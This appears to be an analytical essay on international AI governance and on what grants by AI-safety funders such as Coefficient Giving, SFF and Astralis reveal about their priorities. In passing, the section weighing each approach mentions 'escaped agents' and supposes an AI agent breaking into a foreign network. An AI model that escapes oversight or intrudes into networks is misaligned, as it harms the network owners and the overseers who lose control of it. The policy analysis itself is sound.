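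Supporters of middle powers prefer the landmine ban as a precedent. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to negotiate a treaty outside the UN's consensus process, and 122 states signed it 14 months later. The United States, China and Russia did not sign, but the treaty still changed what many armies did. Its members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and for years the United States largely avoided using or exporting them.

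The landmine treaty did a lot of good without the great powers because many of the states that signed it owned mines and gave them up. This approach would work less well for AI, because the United States and China have most of the computing power for frontier AI, and members of a ban that neither joined would have little to give up.

The landmine ban has also weakened as fear of war has grown. The United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Most of the departing countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty. An AI agreement without China or the United States could weaken in the same way, because members might keep to it only until they thought a rival's AI threatened them.

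### Where the events favor each case

The EU and California both bound American developers while Congress was still writing drafts, so the strict version of the Washington argument, that federal rules must come first, is wrong. A weaker version holds, because nobody else has the White House's kind of control over American developers. By making a request, it affected who could see unreleased models, faster than the European Commission could open a case, and it reversed itself within weeks. So far it has used this control mostly for cybersecurity and national advantage. That is far from what AI safety funders want, which makes a change in American policy valuable.

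States can bind developers without Washington or Beijing if they have a large market and a law, as the EU does. The signatories of the Paris Call have no joint law and got only promises. That is discouraging for a funder who hopes Britain will lead by inviting other countries to cooperate, but Britain has had more success with methods. Testing before release, the practice AISI did most to develop, now appears in the Paris Call and in all three proposals in Congress.

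The case for Geneva has the least evidence behind it so far. The scientific panel reported in July, and no state has publicly tied a new commitment to its findings. Governments have responded far more visibly to particular models and incidents, as when Trahan cited Mythos and the Commission asked about the escaped agents. Shared science does have one link to binding rules, through the EU. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report that came out of the Bletchley summit, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code.

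Direct dialogue between Washington and Beijing has produced meetings at the highest level and a channel for communicating about incidents, sooner than supporters of a Washington-first approach would have expected, but it has not produced an agreed text. The channel will be more useful than the guardrails if officials in both capitals use it the next time an AI agent breaks into a foreign network.

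## What grants can and cannot show about funders' beliefs

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) nearly eight times as much per year as it gave the Simon Institute in Geneva. It may well think Washington matters far more than the UN, but the grants don't prove it. A funder that considered the two equally important could have made the same grants for other reasons.

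"Matters more" is also ambiguous. Funders have to decide where the next dollar will do the most good, which may not be the place that matters most for AI policy. Someone who thinks Washington is by far the most important place might still give to Geneva because so many others already fund work in Washington.

### Groups, founders and costs

Funders have few groups to choose from in Geneva. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended money for at least seven American policy groups in 2025 and only one in Geneva. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient's international work, described a similar difficulty in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writing that many critical gaps remained for which his team hadn't received good applications.

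When Coefficient Giving starts a group itself, it tends to look for a founder in the places American groups come from. It thinks that many people who could start useful projects now work at frontier AI companies. Most of those people live around San Francisco, some in London, and very few in Geneva. An engineer who leaves an AI company to start a policy group will probably start it near home. Coefficient's early 2026 job notice, *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, lists offices in San Francisco and Washington and shared workspaces in New York and London.

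Still, a shortage of groups is a weaker excuse for Coefficient than for a funder that only reads applications, because Coefficient could have searched for someone to run a second Geneva group if it had made one a high priority. Muehlhauser's examples of projects he wanted someone to start were a scorecard for AI companies, more outside auditors, and better technology for monitoring models' reasoning or verifying agreements. Only verification has an obvious link to international rules, and engineers could work on it anywhere.

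Funders probably also favor American groups because their staff time is limited and American groups tend to be larger. Investigating a group that needs $700,000 a year may take nearly as long as investigating one that needs $6 million. Coefficient Giving reports that its grantmakers on catastrophic risks are each responsible for an average of more than $10 million a year, so investigating a small foreign group takes time they could spend on a larger grant. In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving preferred to leave projects costing less than $200,000 a year to other funders.

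Grants can also be unequal because, according to the same call, Coefficient usually starts a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then considers a larger renewal if the work goes well. The Simon Institute's award was in the starting range, while the big IAPS award followed earlier support. This might explain why the gap widened in 2025, but IAPS was already getting four or five times as much in 2024.

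Higher costs in Washington explain very little of the funding gap between IAPS and the Simon Institute. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving offered between $151,800 and $189,000 for its most junior grantmaking job, depending on team and location. The top figure, about 25% above the bottom one, was for its Washington team. If IAPS's costs were higher than the Simon Institute's by the same proportion, adjusting for them would lower the funding ratio only from 7.9 to 6.3. Even that adjustment is generous, because Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world. IAPS may have a much larger staff, but groups can hire large staffs only when somebody funds them, so staff size doesn't explain why funders gave IAPS more.

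### American rules on foreign grants

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, and American private foundations face extra rules when they give abroad. They can easily give to a group that the US tax agency, the IRS, has recognized as a public charity. *IRS Provides New Guidance to Simplify International Grantmaking by Private Foundations*, from the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, notes that foreign charities generally don't have that recognition. When a charity lacks it, a foundation can avoid a tax on the grant in two ways, according to the IRS.

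One way for a foundation to fund a foreign group is to make an equivalency determination, a good-faith conclusion that the group is the equivalent of an American public charity. A lawyer, accountant or licensed tax agent has to give written advice, which the foundation can generally rely on for two tax periods. A foundation that makes this determination doesn't also have to supervise the spending (Federal Register, 2015).

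The other is expenditure responsibility, in which the foundation does supervise the spending. IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* sets out what that involves:

1. Before the grant, the foundation looks into the group's history, managers and practices.
2. An officer of the group signs an agreement to keep records, report every year, and repay any money spent on something else.
3. The agreement also forbids using the money to influence legislation or elections.
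4. The foundation collects the group's reports and describes the grant on its own annual tax return.

The tax agency is strict about grant reporting. In one ruling, a foundation left a grant off its return and added it after the deadline, but the agency still treated the grant as taxable. Managers who knowingly approve a taxable grant can also owe tax.

Neither route is quick. According to the Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility*, funders often choose expenditure responsibility because an equivalency determination requires so much information at the start, but they may then have to monitor the grant for several years. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Final Regulations Provide Guidance for Private Foundations Making Foreign Grants* calls expenditure responsibility "costly and time-consuming." Coefficient warned in its call that groups without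 American charitable status would need more due diligence, and that other countries' rules on foreign money might cause delays.

These costs matter most for small grants. If the paperwork cost $15,000 (an invented figure), it would add 15% to the cost of a $100,000 grant but only about 1% to the cost of the Simon Institute's $1.46 million grant. Open Philanthropy made that grant anyway, along with larger ones to CLTR and the University of Oxford. According to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation*, it also recommended $300,000 in July 2024 for a Canadian think tank's project on international cooperation over AI risks. Foreign groups can also avoid the paperwork by having an American charity receive the money for them, as happens with some SFF grants, or by having an American parent, as GovAI does. The rules may have kept some small foreign groups from starting, but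 they can't explain much of an eightfold gap between two established ones.

The rules may do more to limit how foreign groups spend the money. An American public charity can use part of a general support grant for lobbying, within legal limits, if the foundation didn't earmark it for that. A London group that gets its grant under expenditure responsibility can't use any of it to lobby Parliament for a new law. The ban also applies to foundation grants to American social welfare organizations, which can otherwise lobby much more freely than charities. Grant lists therefore leave out most money for lobbying, and probably understate the gap between Washington and Geneva.

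### Other donors and changing audiences

Coefficient might give little to Geneva because it expects other funders to support work there. The Astralis Foundation concentrates on Europe and Asia, and the Packard Foundation helps pay for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Manifund reports that in September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a new Berlin-based fund, whose subjects include international agreements and ways to verify them. That fund came too late to explain grants made in 2024 and 2025, but it could affect Coefficient's future grants.

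Other European funding is a poor substitute. European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* counts 20 funders that have awarded a total of €13.6 million since 2020. The money went to public interest groups in 27 countries that want AI to serve people and society, a much broader aim than preventing catastrophes. The total is also not much larger than the IAPS award alone.

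Coefficient also advises other donors, which makes it harder to tell whose beliefs a grant reflects. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a center that studies philanthropy, Cari Tuna said that Coefficient directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Dustin Moskovitz. That was roughly a fifth of its total across all causes. In its AI governance call, Coefficient told applicants that more than 20 other philanthropists wanted to hear about grants it recommended. If one of them funded a Geneva group on Coefficient's advice, the grant would reflect Coefficient's judgment but might not appear in any public list.

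Some of the Astralis Foundation's grants may have started as another funder's recommendations. In its advertisement for a fund lead, Astralis said it wanted to develop its own expertise in international AI governance and reduce its "reliance on external recommendations." It didn't say whose recommendations. If some were Coefficient's, the two funders' lists of grants are not independent evidence, and Coefficient may value work in Europe and Asia more than its own grants suggest.

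Grantees can also change after the money arrives. GovAI opened its Washington fellowship several months after Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, received $25.6 million in general support from Coefficient in 2025 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco the next year. Sorting grants by current address would credit the funder with a choice that BlueDot made later. A group's work at the time the funder chose it is a better guide. In its call, Coefficient says it expects groups receiving general support to continue the kind of work they have already done well.

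A single researcher can have several audiences. Markus Anderljung, according to a GovAI staff profile, has helped draft the EU's code of practice, advised the British Cabinet Office while on loan there, and joined an OECD expert group. Anderljung is also an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security in Washington. A grant that pays such a researcher's salary can't sensibly count as support for policy work in only one capital.

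### An invented example

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to conclude from a funding ratio. Suppose there are three possible main reasons for the funding gap between IAPS and the Simon Institute, and the outsider starts by thinking them equally likely. The outsider multiplies the probability of each explanation by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The numbers in the table are invented.

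| Main reason for the gap | At the start | Chance of seeing this ratio | After the ratio | Chance of the refusal | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The funder thinks Washington is worth more | 33% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 64% |
| Geneva lacks fundable groups | 33% | 50% | 33% | 10% | 11% |
| Other funders cover Geneva | 33% | 40% | 27% | 30% | 26% |

The explanations start out equally likely, so after the first update, the probability that the funder thinks Washington is worth more is 60 ÷ (60 + 50 + 40), or 40%. That is only seven percentage points higher than before, because the ratio would be fairly unsurprising under any of the explanations.

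Now suppose the outsider learns that a Geneva group with room to grow asked the same funder for more money and was refused. This would be surprising if the funder's only problem were a lack of groups to support. The calculation is

(0.40 × 0.50) ÷ (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.33 × 0.10 + 0.27 × 0.30) ≈ 0.64.

So one refusal raises the probability by 24 points, more than three times as much as the ratio did. (The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

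The result depends on whether the outsider has listed the right explanations. Suppose the outsider adds a fourth, that the funder's staff had no time to investigate, and thinks it makes both the ratio and the refusal 50% likely. If all four start at 25%, the probability that the funder thinks Washington is worth more ends at about 42%, and the probability of the staff shortage explanation ends at 35%. Coefficient says that staff time is its main constraint, so leaving out this explanation would be a serious mistake in its case.

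### Better evidence than amounts

A published strategy is the best evidence, because it gives the funder's reasons as well as its choices. It still needs careful reading, because job notices have to attract applicants, impact reports have to attract donors, and a grantmaker's blog post may give only personal opinions, as Muehlhauser's 2023 case for the United States did.

Refusals come next, provided the reason is known. Muehlhauser listed several reasons why a group that Coefficient thinks well of might still be short of money:

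- The group wants to rely on more than one funder, and money from others is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- It could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It only recently became able to spend more, and Coefficient can't keep checking every grantee.
- It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

Of these reasons, only a group's failure to meet Coefficient's standard reflects a judgment about the value of the extra work, and even that judgment may be more about the group than the place. Outsiders seldom learn which reason applies. Coefficient didn't plan to give feedback on most of the short proposals it received in its AI governance call, and it expects to keep turning down good proposals as its budget grows. Someone replying to Muehlhauser suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which reason applied to each group. That would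 help SFF choose. If Coefficient also published the reasons with the groups' consent, outsiders could learn far more from them than from the grant amounts.

Founders Pledge decided early on not to recommend the Simon Institute because of the institute's short record, a rare case in which the reason for a refusal is known. The decision suggests caution about a new group but provides almost no evidence about Founders Pledge's view of the UN.

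Renewals rank third. By the time a grant runs out, the funder knows the group, so it can't easily blame a low offer on lack of information. In September 2026 Coefficient described a renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, of $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four. Muehlhauser was one of the two people who recommended the renewal. Coefficient has been encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for more, so a Geneva group offered the same amount as before could reasonably suspect that it wasn't among them. A cut or a refusal would be stronger evidence.

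Hiring is weaker evidence because it depends on who applies. According to Muehlhauser, Coefficient routinely hires fewer people in a round than it had planned, so the lack of a specialist may only mean that nobody suitable accepted the job. Successful hires are also hard to interpret. Ed Williams joined the international team in May 2026 after working on data center policy in the British civil service (Coefficient Giving, *Ed Williams*). His knowledge of British government should help the team assess groups in London, but Coefficient may have hired him for his general ability.

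Team structure is the weakest of the five kinds of evidence. Coefficient said it divided its policy work so that Muehlhauser would no longer have to handle American grants, and a funder can reorganize its staff without changing its views.

### Four funders' beliefs

Coefficient Giving has stated fairly clearly that it values both American and international work. In its call, it listed international governance as one of six subjects and asked for "paths to effective, broad, and multilateral AI governance." It hasn't published a ranking of the two. The best available hint is that it expected each new Washington grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Even two of them allocating $20 million each would total $40 million a year, more than 50 times the Simon Institute's yearly grant.

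Coefficient probably expects to find far more work worth funding in Washington than in Geneva. It is not known whether Coefficient thinks American rules must come before international ones. The budget of Muehlhauser's team would help settle this, especially if it separated international work from projects like Epoch that aren't aimed at any particular government. So would a list of the international groups Coefficient has recommended to other donors.

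SFF has no single set of beliefs, because its evaluators disagree by design and it now has two main funders. Jaan Tallinn doesn't specify in his published priorities which government should act first, but he has more recently promised at least $5 million toward a prize for frontier AI companies that inspect each other's security under independent supervision. Companies could do this without waiting for Congress, Parliament or the UN, so Tallinn evidently thinks some coordination can start among developers.

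The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list is more informative than earlier ones because it shows Moskovitz's and Tallinn's shares separately. It lists $771,000 from Moskovitz and at most $104,000 from Tallinn for FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that organized the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. For the Foresight Institute, it lists $51,000 from Moskovitz and up to $1,062,000 from Tallinn. But the funders delegate much of the choice to evaluators, so these differences partly reflect which evaluators each funder trusted.

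The totals for SFF's tracks don't reflect a plan either. SFF expected its freedom track to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2026, but the track recommended $31.22 million, more than any other. Some evaluators' recommendations never became grants because SFF's administrators declined to forward the applications, after a process that its chief executive admitted had caused confusion and a backlash. A group missing from the 2026 list may therefore have had an evaluator who wanted to fund it. Nobody outside SFF knows whether any of the blocked applications concerned international work.

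Astralis has the clearest published strategy of the four, which is to give "where others can't," mainly in Europe and Asia. That strategy is about where extra money from Astralis would help most. Its leaders could think Washington matters more than Brussels and Beijing combined and still give elsewhere, because American donors already fund Washington. Their grants would look much the same if they thought Washington mattered less.

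Astralis's grants are also harder to read as evidence of its own beliefs because the fund lead's job included balancing "donor and impact considerations." A grant in Stockholm or Vienna might partly reflect what a Swedish or Austrian donor wanted to support. The size of Astralis's grant to the Simon Institute is also unknown. A large grant would be good evidence that Astralis believes in working through the UN.

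Founders Pledge has said that the world needs "new systems of global governance" as well as less tension between the great powers. Its grants for dialogues relate more closely to reducing tension than to creating new systems of governance. None of the ten grants its catastrophic risks fund made in 2025 went to a group that works mainly with the UN. The closest was a $100,000 grant to add advanced AI to the curriculum of the Arms Control Negotiation Academy, which trains arms control specialists from around the world.

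The fund's largest grant of the year, $400,000, was for research and advocacy on how to end a nuclear war once it has started. The fund's staff developed the proposal with one of the researchers, so it is better evidence of their own priorities than a grant to a group that applied. It suggests that the fund cares more about keeping rival states from disaster than about any particular forum for AI rules. That may no longer be true, because the staff member whose research inspired the grant stopped co-leading the fund in 2026. The Simon Institute now has a much longer record than when Founders Pledge reviewed it, so a second review would show whether the short record was the only obstacle.
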